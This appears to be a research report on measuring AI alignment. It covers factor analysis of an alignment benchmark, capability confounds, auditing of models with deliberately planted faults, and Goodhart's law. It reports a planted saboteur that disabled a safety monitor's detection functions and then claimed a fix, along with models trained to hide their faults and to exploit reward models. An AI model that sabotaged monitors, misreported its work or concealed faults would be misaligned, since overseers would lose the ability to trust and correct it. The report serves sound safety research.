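As a judge, Claude does not seem to favour its own family much. On about 450 conversations, it rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than the others, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated Claude models 0.39 and 0.35 points higher. But GPT-5.2 gave an average score of 3.43, while Claude gave 4.06. Since a pass requires a score of 4, the published pass rates depend a good deal on the choice of judge.

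Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score (4.66) and Mistral Large 3 the lowest (2.92). Average scores were highest for corrigibility (4.24) and lowest for non-manipulation (3.52).

### The first principal component

Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis to examine whether the 37 behaviours vary together. Each model's 37 scores place it at a point in a 37-dimensional space. The first component is the direction in which the 24 models' points are most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If models that do well on one behaviour tend to do well on all the others, most of the spread lies along the first component. A behaviour's loading on a component is its correlation with that component.

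The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%. The first figure mostly reflects the average correlation between behaviours, which was .54. If every pair among $k$ behaviours had the same correlation $\bar r$, the first component's share would be

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}{k},$$

which is 55% for $k = 37$ and $\bar r = .54$. The actual share is a little higher because some behaviours are more closely related than others.

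Random scores also have a first component, so Petrova and Burden compared theirs with what chance would produce. With 24 models and 37 behaviours, the first component of random scores explained more than about 14% of the variance only one time in twenty. The behaviours clearly vary together across these models. Petrova and Burden call the common component a general alignment factor, analogous to the general factor in research on human intelligence.

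| Category | Scenarios | Average loading on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Non-manipulation | 239 | .907 |
| Scheming | 166 | .787 |
| Safety | 104 | .770 |
| Honesty | 217 | .690 |
| Robustness | 75 | .574 |
| Corrigibility | 103 | .554 |

The averages include some low loadings on behaviours that matter for keeping control of AI systems. Accepting valid corrections loaded at .468, behaving properly when aware of a test at .365, and not deliberately underperforming at .232. Most models scored near the maximum on all three, so there were few real differences for any component to capture. Someone who knew only a model's general score would learn little about these behaviours.

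Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, −.113. Petrova and Burden suggest that models with high general scores show less self-preserving behaviour, but their scoring rule implies the opposite. In their example, a model scores 5 for supporting its own kill switch, so a high score means little self-preservation. A negative loading then means that models with high general scores did slightly worse at accepting shutdown. But with 24 models, a correlation of −.113 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.49 to .30, so it is safer to conclude that acceptance of shutdown, as this test measures it, has no clear relation to the general score.

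### What else could produce a single factor

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 models are few for 37 behaviours. Researchers who look for factors usually want many more cases than variables. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities (2026)*, for example, treats more than 100 models as a requirement and uses 156 for ten benchmarks. Earlier work on capability illustrates the risk of using too few models. Petrova and Burden report that one study of 29 models found three separate factors, while another of 591 models found a strong general one.

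They argue that several indicators agree, including the large first component, the mostly positive correlations (95.3% of pairs) and a Cronbach's alpha of .978. But all of these summarise the same table of correlations, so their agreement adds little. Alpha can be high even when a test measures two unrelated things. Suppose 18 behaviours correlated .6 with one another, the other 19 did the same, and the two groups were uncorrelated. Alpha would still be about .94, because there are so many behaviours.

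A single judge could also make the behaviours look more alike than they are. The judge sees each conversation separately, but a model's style recurs in all of them, and a careful, polite tone might earn some credit for every behaviour. Campbell and Fiske's schoolchildren showed a similar effect. The F1 of 0.11 for faults fits this explanation, though it comes from a sample with few clear failures. The strongest correlations also fit, since four of the top five link behaviours from different categories, such as refusing to take part in deception and resisting a gradual escalation of requests (.936).

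Petrova and Burden already have some of the data they would need to test this. If Claude scored one behaviour and GPT-5.2 scored another, a correlation between the two sets of scores couldn't come from one judge's general impression. If the correlations stayed near .54, the case for a real common factor would be much stronger.

Differences between developers could also make the scores correlate. A company that invests heavily in safety training probably trains its models to be honest, resist manipulation and accept correction, so these behaviours would correlate across companies even if they were unconnected inside a model. The published scores are consistent with this explanation. In a recalculation, differences between the nine developers account for about 85% of the variance in the models' overall scores, or 76% after correcting for the number of developers. In this respect, the sample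 is closer to nine independent cases than to 24.

Petrova and Burden raise this possibility themselves, and it affects two uses they propose for the general factor. They suggest that training one behaviour may improve others, but common training would produce the same correlations without any such transfer. To test for transfer, a researcher would have to train a model on honesty alone and see whether, say, its resistance to manipulation improved. They also suggest testing a few behaviours instead of all 37. That could work for now under either explanation, but if common training is the cause, the short test would stop predicting the other behaviours as soon as a developer trained only the ones it includes.

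### Capability as a rival explanation

A more familiar objection is that alignment scores mostly measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this objection and ran the first large test of it in *Safetywashing*. The term means presenting a capability improvement as a safety improvement.

They start with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They standardise the scores so that every benchmark counts equally, then use the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variance, as each model's capability score. They then calculate Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on a safety benchmark. For context, they cite a correlation of .815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams that measure much the same thing. They treat correlations below .40 as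 low.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Answering in ways people prefer | .79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | .33 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −.37 |
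| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −.50 |
| Sycophancy test | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −.67 |

By this standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA add little to a set of capability tests. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to correlate with capability than tests of how models tend to behave, but they advise measuring the correlation in each case. Changing the scoring rule can change the correlation. They measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. One measure correlated .20 with accuracy, while the other, the Brier score, correlated .96 because it also rewards correct answers.

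The correlations alone don't determine whether a score is valid. Ren and colleagues describe the last two results in the table as low, but −.67 is a strong negative correlation, so capability still predicts a good part of the sycophancy ranking. A valid measure may also have a high positive correlation with capability, since some kinds of good behaviour may improve as models become more capable. For example, a model that understands a request better is less likely to cause harm by accident. The correlation also depends on which models exist at the time. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more misconceptions, but even larger models later did better.

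Petrova and Burden tested their factor against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many capability benchmarks. Across the 19 models with both scores, the correlation was .72, so the two measures share about 52% of their variance. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about .40 to .88, so the shared variance could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 78%.

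Even an exact figure of 52% wouldn't show that capability causes good behaviour. Companies with more money can hire more people for both capability and safety work, and newer models tend to benefit from progress in both. Either would make capability and good behaviour correlate even if neither caused the other. The other 48% can't all be attributed to alignment, because it also includes the judge's errors, differences in style and chance.

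A partial correlation gives a rough idea of what would be left of the general factor without capability. It estimates how far two behaviours, $x$ and $y$, correlate among models of equal capability, $c$:

$$r_{xy\cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}.$$

A typical behaviour has a loading of about .78 on the general factor, so if it relates to capability only through that factor, its correlation with capability is about .78 × .72 = .56. Controlling for capability then lowers the typical correlation between two behaviours from .54 to about .33. Capability therefore probably accounts for much, but not all, of the common factor. The rest could come from the judge or from developers' habit of training all the behaviours together.

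MASK offers some evidence that honesty can be measured separately from capability, since its honesty score did not rise with training compute as its accuracy score did. Experiments that changed honesty without changing model size are better evidence. Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful, which raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 points and that of Llama-2-13B by 8.8. Adjusting the models' internal representations towards honesty raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively. A measure of honesty should respond in this way, but MASK counts an evasive answer as not lying, so some of the improvement could be evasion.

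Results from MASK and from Petrova and Burden's benchmark are hard to reconcile. Most honesty behaviours in Petrova and Burden's benchmark load strongly on a factor that rises with capability, while honesty on MASK falls as training compute rises. GPT-4o scores slightly above Llama 3.1 405B overall on Petrova and Burden's benchmark but lies far more often on MASK. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different sets of models and an overall score is not an honesty score. Both benchmarks lack convergent evidence, and running their honesty tests on the same models would show whether they agree.

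### Studies with more models

Two larger studies from 2026 are evidence against a single factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly. Three factors, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% and fitted well. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was only .01, so how readily a model refuses harmful requests is almost useless for predicting how truthful it is.

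One of the eight benchmarks, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that did well on two leading tests of refusing harmful requests did worse on this one, with correlations between −.67 and −.77. A developer could raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests of every kind. Petrova and Burden may have found a single factor partly because many of their scenarios reward a model for resisting what the user wants, so a general readiness to push back would help on most of them. A perfect score in their study does require helpfulness, but adding more scenarios in which the model should simply comply would be a harder test of the factor.

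The three-factor result has its own weakness, which is that the factors line up with how the benchmarks were scored. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored each benchmark with the method its designers had prescribed. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal factor, and smaller automatic scorers handled the two in the truthfulness factor. The two in the contextual harm factor were the only ones scored by matching text strings. The groups could therefore partly reflect scoring methods, the problem that Campbell and Fiske designed their procedure to detect. The refusal factor is the most credible, because a shared judge wouldn't obviously make strict models do worse on OR-Bench-Hard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also say they can't settle whether there are two factors or three, and that their names for the factors are summaries that still need validation.

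Even refusing harmful requests may not be a single disposition. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for one in HELM Safety, a collection of safety benchmarks. On three of the four datasets they considered, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had results for 81 models on 398 items. It contains direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

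Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. Their measure of error was .470 when they gave each AI model one general refusal ability, and .258 when they gave it a separate ability for each of the three kinds of request. That gap slightly exaggerates the benefit of separate abilities, which still predicted better than a more flexible statistical model with only one ability (.322). One possible reason is that an AI model might fail to reproduce a copyrighted text because it never memorised it, which has nothing to do with refusing to help build a weapon.

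The evidence is mixed. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages? (2026)* reports strong evidence for a single dimension in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. The first factor was 7.4 times as large as the second, close to the ratio of 7.7 in Petrova and Burden's results. The study also cites a high Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin value, but that measure indicates whether data suit factor analysis, not how many factors there are. MultiJail covers only refusal, so its result supports a common tendency to refuse harmful requests but can't show that refusal correlates with truthfulness or acceptance of shutdown.

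### A worked example with transparency ratings

Quite different scores can also correlate highly. Eight developers appear in both Wan and colleagues' 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts what companies disclose, and Petrova and Burden's benchmark. The comparison below, calculated for this report, uses each developer's total on the index and its best model's average score on the benchmark.

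| Developer | Transparency score (rank) | Best model on the benchmark | Alignment score (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 (1) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.66 (1) | 0 |
| Google | 41 (2) | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 4.00 (3) | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 (3) | GPT-5.2 | 4.53 (2) | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 (4) | DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.80 (4) | 0 |
| Meta | 31 (5) | Llama 4 Maverick | 3.51 (7) | 4 |
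| Alibaba | 26 (6) | Qwen3 235B | 3.77 (5) | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 (7) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 3.16 (8) | 1 |
| xAI | 14 (8) | Grok 4.1 | 3.72 (6) | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 12. With $n = 8$ developers, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{8 \times 63} \approx .857.$$

This is higher than the correlation between the SAT and ACT mathematics sections, but it changes with small choices of method. Using the average of each developer's models gives .76, and ranking the best models by pass rate gives .71. Most of the agreement comes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Among the other five developers, the correlation is .50 with average scores and −.10 with pass rates. A company near the top of both lists might still be tempted to present its transparency score as evidence that its models are aligned.

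The two scores also mostly describe different models. The index covers the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, while most of the best models in the table came later. Only two of those eight best models, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, belong to model families that the index scored.

The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are missing because Petrova and Burden didn't test their models. If these three had ranked below the other eight, in order of transparency among themselves, the correlation across all 11 companies would have been about −.25. If they had taken the top three places in the same order, it would have been about .95. There is some reason to expect a lower figure. Developers of open-weight models are more transparent on average than developers of closed models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency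 Index*, but closed models score about 0.65 points higher than open ones on Petrova and Burden's benchmark. Leaving out IBM and AI21 Labs, the two most transparent open-weight developers, largely hides the difference in transparency.

Even a stable correlation of .86 would have other explanations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have large staffs and budgets, which can support both documentation and safety training. Their models are also among the most capable, and capability correlates with the alignment score. Eight companies are too few to separate these influences statistically.

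If the correlation held for new companies, a buyer could still use transparency as a rough predictor of a model's behaviour without knowing why it worked. But this wouldn't make transparency a measure of alignment, because companies raised their transparency scores by replying to the provisional ones, without changing their models.

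## Testing the tests on models with known faults

Correlations between tests can't show how often a test misses a faulty model, because all the tests may miss the same ones. Measuring that requires models with known faults. Nobody has a complete list of faults for models in ordinary use, so researchers deliberately train a fault into a model and check whether a test finds it. They call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

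### From a planted fault to a detection rate

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment at Anthropic that shows the whole procedure. The experiment tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch a model that was sabotaging the company.

The researchers first chose a fault to plant, which was sabotaging Anthropic's own work while behaving normally elsewhere. They told a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage such work, collected its replies, deleted the instructions and the private reasoning, and trained new models on what was left. They made three models this way, training one of them also on invented documents about Claude turning against Anthropic.

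Next they checked that the models had the fault the tests were meant to detect. On Anthropic coding tasks kept out of training, all three saboteurs sometimes took clearly destructive actions, while two comparison models without the fault never did.

In the blind test that followed, an automated agent held conversations with all five models, using about 700 different starting instructions. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to read the results and decide which models were saboteurs. In one conversation, a saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists, then reported the problem as fixed.

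The auditor classified all five models correctly, detecting all three faulty models and raising no false alarms on the other two. Five models are too few to estimate either rate precisely. With 95% confidence, the detection rate, or sensitivity, could be as low as about 37%, and the false alarm rate could be as high as about 78%.

The automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A detection rate therefore describes the whole procedure, including the people who read the output. The rate in this test applies only to saboteurs that nobody had trained to hide.

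### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 10% of models have some fault and that a test wrongly flags 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound, and 855 of the sound ones pass. How much a pass means then depends on how many faulty models pass with them. If $f$ is the share of faulty models, $s$ the sensitivity and $a$ the false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{f(1-s)}{f(1-s) + (1-f)(1-a)}.$$

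| Sensitivity | Faulty models that pass | All models that pass | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 856 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 40 | 895 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 90 | 945 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |

If a model has a 10% chance of a fault before the test, passing a test with 10% sensitivity barely lowers that chance. At 5% sensitivity, the test flags faulty and sound models equally often, so a pass doesn't change the chance at all. A developer who believes the sensitivity is 99% when it is 10% will underestimate the risk remaining after a pass by a factor of about 80. Sensitivity could fall that far if a model recognises the test and behaves well during it.

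The 10% share of faulty models is an assumption. Experiments with planted faults can't measure the real share, because the researchers choose how many models to make faulty. But these experiments can estimate how much a pass should change the odds that a model is faulty. A pass multiplies those odds, whatever they were, by $(1-s)/(1-a)$, where $s$ is the test's sensitivity and $a$ is its false alarm rate. With 5% false alarms, the multiplier is about 0.01 at 99% sensitivity, 0.42 at 60% and 0.95 at 10%.

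### The hidden-objective experiment

Anthropic's test of its audit followed the design of an earlier experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Many developers train chat models using a reward model, a second model that scores replies as a stand-in for human judgment. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of writing whatever reward models score highly, even when users would be worse off, and trained it to conceal that it was doing so.

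Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. Successful methods included searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The result suggests that access matters a great deal, though four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill.

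*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025), an Alignment Forum post by the experiment's lead author, explains that this model was a good test because it could state its goal but normally didn't, and because it showed bad behaviours that nobody had trained into it directly. In a comment under the post, Marks estimates that building the model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work for one person, though he thought a similar model would take 1.5 to 3 months by the time he was writing. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication.

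Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaces them with AI agents that can start afresh as often as researchers like. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. The researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game, so these rates may be too high.

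Another of Anthropic's agents is more relevant to benchmarks, because it writes a test for a behaviour that researchers name. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from those without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, which developers are also most likely to overlook.

### Auditing tools across many models

One planted objective can't show whether a tool works on other faults, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B. The models cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations on AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then made two models from each version, using a different method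 to train each one not to confess.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each run it could name up to ten suspected behaviours, and the run counted as a success if at least one was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | How the tool works | Success rate |
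|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes varied passages for the target to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The target writes the user's messages instead of the assistant's | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target has to continue replies whose opening words are already written | 51.6% |
| Petri | An automated auditor supplies conversations from a standard set of scenarios | 30.9% |
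| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent worse. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating these false admissions. The agent also neglected good tools. Without a helper model, it did not use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

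How the researchers planted the fault mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents and then learned to imitate replies that didn't confess. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which had learned its behaviour from conversations and whose later training had also penalised confessions. On that type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

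If these two rates were sensitivities, a model that passed would, under the earlier assumptions, still have a 5.4% chance of a fault for the easiest type and 8.3% for the hardest. They aren't quite sensitivities, because the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether a model has any serious fault. There is also no false alarm rate, since all 56 models are faulty. A more capable investigator than Haiku might well find more.

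Success rates on such a benchmark can rise quickly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better way of steering models towards honesty. An investigator using it found between 83% and 91% of the planted behaviours, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The paper reports this only for models trained on documents, which Sheshadri and colleagues had found easier to audit.

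### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

The main objection to all of these experiments is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training the model on one narrow subject, which can leave traces that have little to do with the fault. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models that were trained on invented documents to believe false facts. Asking such a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted one. This worked because of quirks in the documents, and a model that picked up a false belief in ordinary training would have no reason to regard it as surprising.

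The best evidence for the objection comes from Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods for each quirk, adjusting the training until the resulting models showed it about equally often. Then they tried to find the quirks with four tools that read or alter a model's internal activity.

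How well the tools worked still varied greatly with the training method. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how an ordinary fault would arise than adding it afterwards, often made it harder to find. The quirk was even harder to find, usually by a wide margin, in models that had learned it from another model's replies. The models had only about a billion parameters. The experiment also didn't compare methods of questioning a model, so it casts more doubt on detection rates for internal tools than on those for ordinary conversation.

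But planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined published models that followed a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The original training had taught some of them to answer only yes or no, and as a side effect, they gave no explanation when an auditor asked for one.

Wang and colleagues also planted racial, gender and age biases in models that answer medical questions. Racially biased models that had kept more of their medical accuracy gave more clues to the bias, whereas gender-biased models that had kept more of their conversational ability gave fewer. Researchers therefore cannot correct a published detection rate by subtracting a fixed amount to allow for planted faults being artificially easy to detect. Wang and colleagues recommend moving a finished model's weights part of the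 way back towards the original, which in one example repaired some of the damage without making the bias rarer. They also propose checks on how natural a planted model is, but warn that researchers could over-optimise for those checks too.

Several replies partly answer the objection. One is to plant faults in varied ways, as AuditBench does, and report the results for each. A tool that works on all four of AuditBench's model types is more likely to detect an unknown fault than a tool that works on only one, though a natural fault could still be unlike any of the planted ones.

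Researchers can also train the models to resist discovery. Before this training, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations to about 9%. The stricter of the two methods cut these rates to about 2% and 1%. This answers the objection that models with planted faults confess when asked. But the training covers only the kinds of questioning that the researchers thought of, so it doesn't reproduce a model that works out for itself when to hide.

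The most direct reply is to test on failures that nobody planted. Marks suggests using released models whose faults were discovered after release, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. The auditor, whether a person or a model, would have to be unaware of the failure.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test their method on both kinds of fault. They retrain a small, random share of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected fault. A model that already has the hidden fault should pick up the behaviour more easily than a sound model would. With planted faults, the method distinguished five models from their sound counterparts after ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to do so. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they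 were built on, though Kane and colleagues had first selected models that clearly showed their planted behaviour.

For a natural fault, Kane and colleagues used an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another team had searched a huge number of prompts and found some that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it rage at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues retrained 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model made false claims at 64% of the level it showed after full retraining. For the other two behaviours, the figure was 0%. They had no comparison model that lacked the fault, so the difference might only mean that false claims about code are easier to learn. They did have comparison models for another natural fault, apparent emotional distress in Google's Gemma 3, and the method picked out the right model.

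An auditor who uses this method has to suspect a particular fault beforehand. Natural faults are also limited as test cases because somebody must already have found them, so a test that catches all the known ones may still miss those that are hard to find.

### Whether auditing research should chase a number

Marks argues in his post that researchers should use results like these to steer the whole field. Designers of training algorithms can check whether the reward goes up, but alignment researchers have no comparable measure. In his view, this makes it hard to recruit people, to tell which ideas are working and to avoid deferring to a few prominent thinkers. He proposes that an auditing researcher's job should be to build tools that raise the success rate of auditing agents on a standard set of faulty models. He adds that this set doesn't exist yet and will have to change as AI does.

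Richard Ngo replied that this would push the field in the wrong direction. He argued that major scientific advances bring new concepts, and that nobody could have specified in advance which problems Darwin's theory would solve. A metric chosen before researchers understand misalignment will probably be bad, and he thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, instead of optimising a proxy that someone else designed.

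Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said critics should judge the particular metric he was proposing on its merits. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight is real. The physicists of 1945 showed they understood the atom by producing a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

Two other researchers questioned the metric. Fabien Roger expected most techniques to find a given fault almost always or almost never, so he saw little value in raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. He thought the hard and valuable part was building good faulty models to test on. Ryan Greenblatt found the proposal reasonable but worried that the test models would differ too much from the systems that concern him most. Questioning current models works well because they are bad at keeping secrets,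 but he didn't expect it to work on those systems.

AuditBench, published half a year later, partly supports both sides. Roger's prediction fits several of its faults. One of these is praising only the work of Anthropic researchers. The agent almost always missed it in ordinary chat, but with helper-assisted user sampling found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A tool with an average success rate of 50% can therefore be excellent for half the faults and useless for the rest.

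The benchmark also did what Marks had hoped, since only a count of successes could have shown that honesty steering, which sounds helpful, made the agent worse. But tools that helped the agent on the easier models often made it worse on the harder ones. A team that chose tools by their scores on the easier models alone would have chosen the wrong ones for the harder models, and nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

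## What happens to a proxy when someone optimises it

If auditing researchers adopted a success rate as their target, as Marks proposes, they would depend on a number they were also trying to raise. The economist Charles Goodhart described the danger in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, observing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell, who had devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Fiske, argued that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote both laws and note that people now apply them much more widely than their originators did.

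Under Goodhart's law, a score stops being informative when someone optimises it, and under Campbell's law, the thing being measured may also get worse. If a developer trains a model to pass an honesty test and the score rises without the model becoming more honest, that illustrates Goodhart's law. If the training also makes the model evasive with ordinary users, it illustrates Campbell's law too.

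### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and the goal it stands for. They call these regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart, and several often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Anyone who picks the models with the highest scores picks partly for quality and partly for luck. Let a model's score be $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is its true quality and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of a model with score $m$ is

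$$E[G \mid M = m] = m \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a safety score of 4 implies an expected quality of 2, and a score of 8 implies 4. In this simple case the scores overstate quality but still rank models correctly on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to deal with, because anyone who knows the two variances can make the same correction.

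The reassuring part of this result depends on how the score's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, score and quality can correlate negatively among the top scores. For example, an automatic judge might grade most replies almost correctly but occasionally give one far too high a score because of its style. Such replies could then take up most of the top of the ranking, and choosing the highest-scoring reply would be worse than choosing one with a slightly lower score.

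Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a score into a range where it relates to the goal differently. For example, users may well have more control over an AI agent that consults them on 20% of its tasks than over one that consults them on 5%. But if a developer raised the consultation rate to 95%, users would get so many questions that they might start approving everything without reading it. The developer could not have learned this from data on agents with rates between 5% and 20%.

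In causal Goodhart, someone changes the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, transparency ratings may correlate with alignment only because a large staff helps with both. A company that hires people to fill in disclosure forms would then raise its rating without changing its models.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the payment. A regulator who required a low lie rate on MASK would create a similar incentive, since a developer could pass by training its model to dodge questions, which MASK doesn't count as lying. The other party could also be the model itself, if it recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

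### Why an earlier correlation may not last

Researchers usually validate a test on models that nobody has optimised for it. Suppose they find that true honesty has a variance of 1 across models and that the test's error has a variance of 0.25. If honesty and error are independent, the score's correlation with honesty is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{1.25}} \approx .89.$$

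Developers now start training for the test. Each model gains some points that have nothing to do with honesty, and some models gain far more than others. If these differences add 3 to the error variance, the correlation falls to $\sqrt{1/4.25} \approx .49$, although every model is as honest as before. The correlation would fall further, and could become negative, if the developers with the least honest models trained hardest for the test.

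The original figure of .89 was correct for the models in the study. A developer who cites it after training a model on the test is applying it to a model the study didn't cover, so someone has to repeat the validation on optimised models.

### Measuring the decline

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimisation affects a reward model's value as a stand-in for human judgment. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

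They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to train the language model itself. The gold score followed a different curve in each case:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's replies have moved from those of the original model. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

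For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 replies. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond the peak, the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, so a developer who saw only the proxy would think training was still going well.

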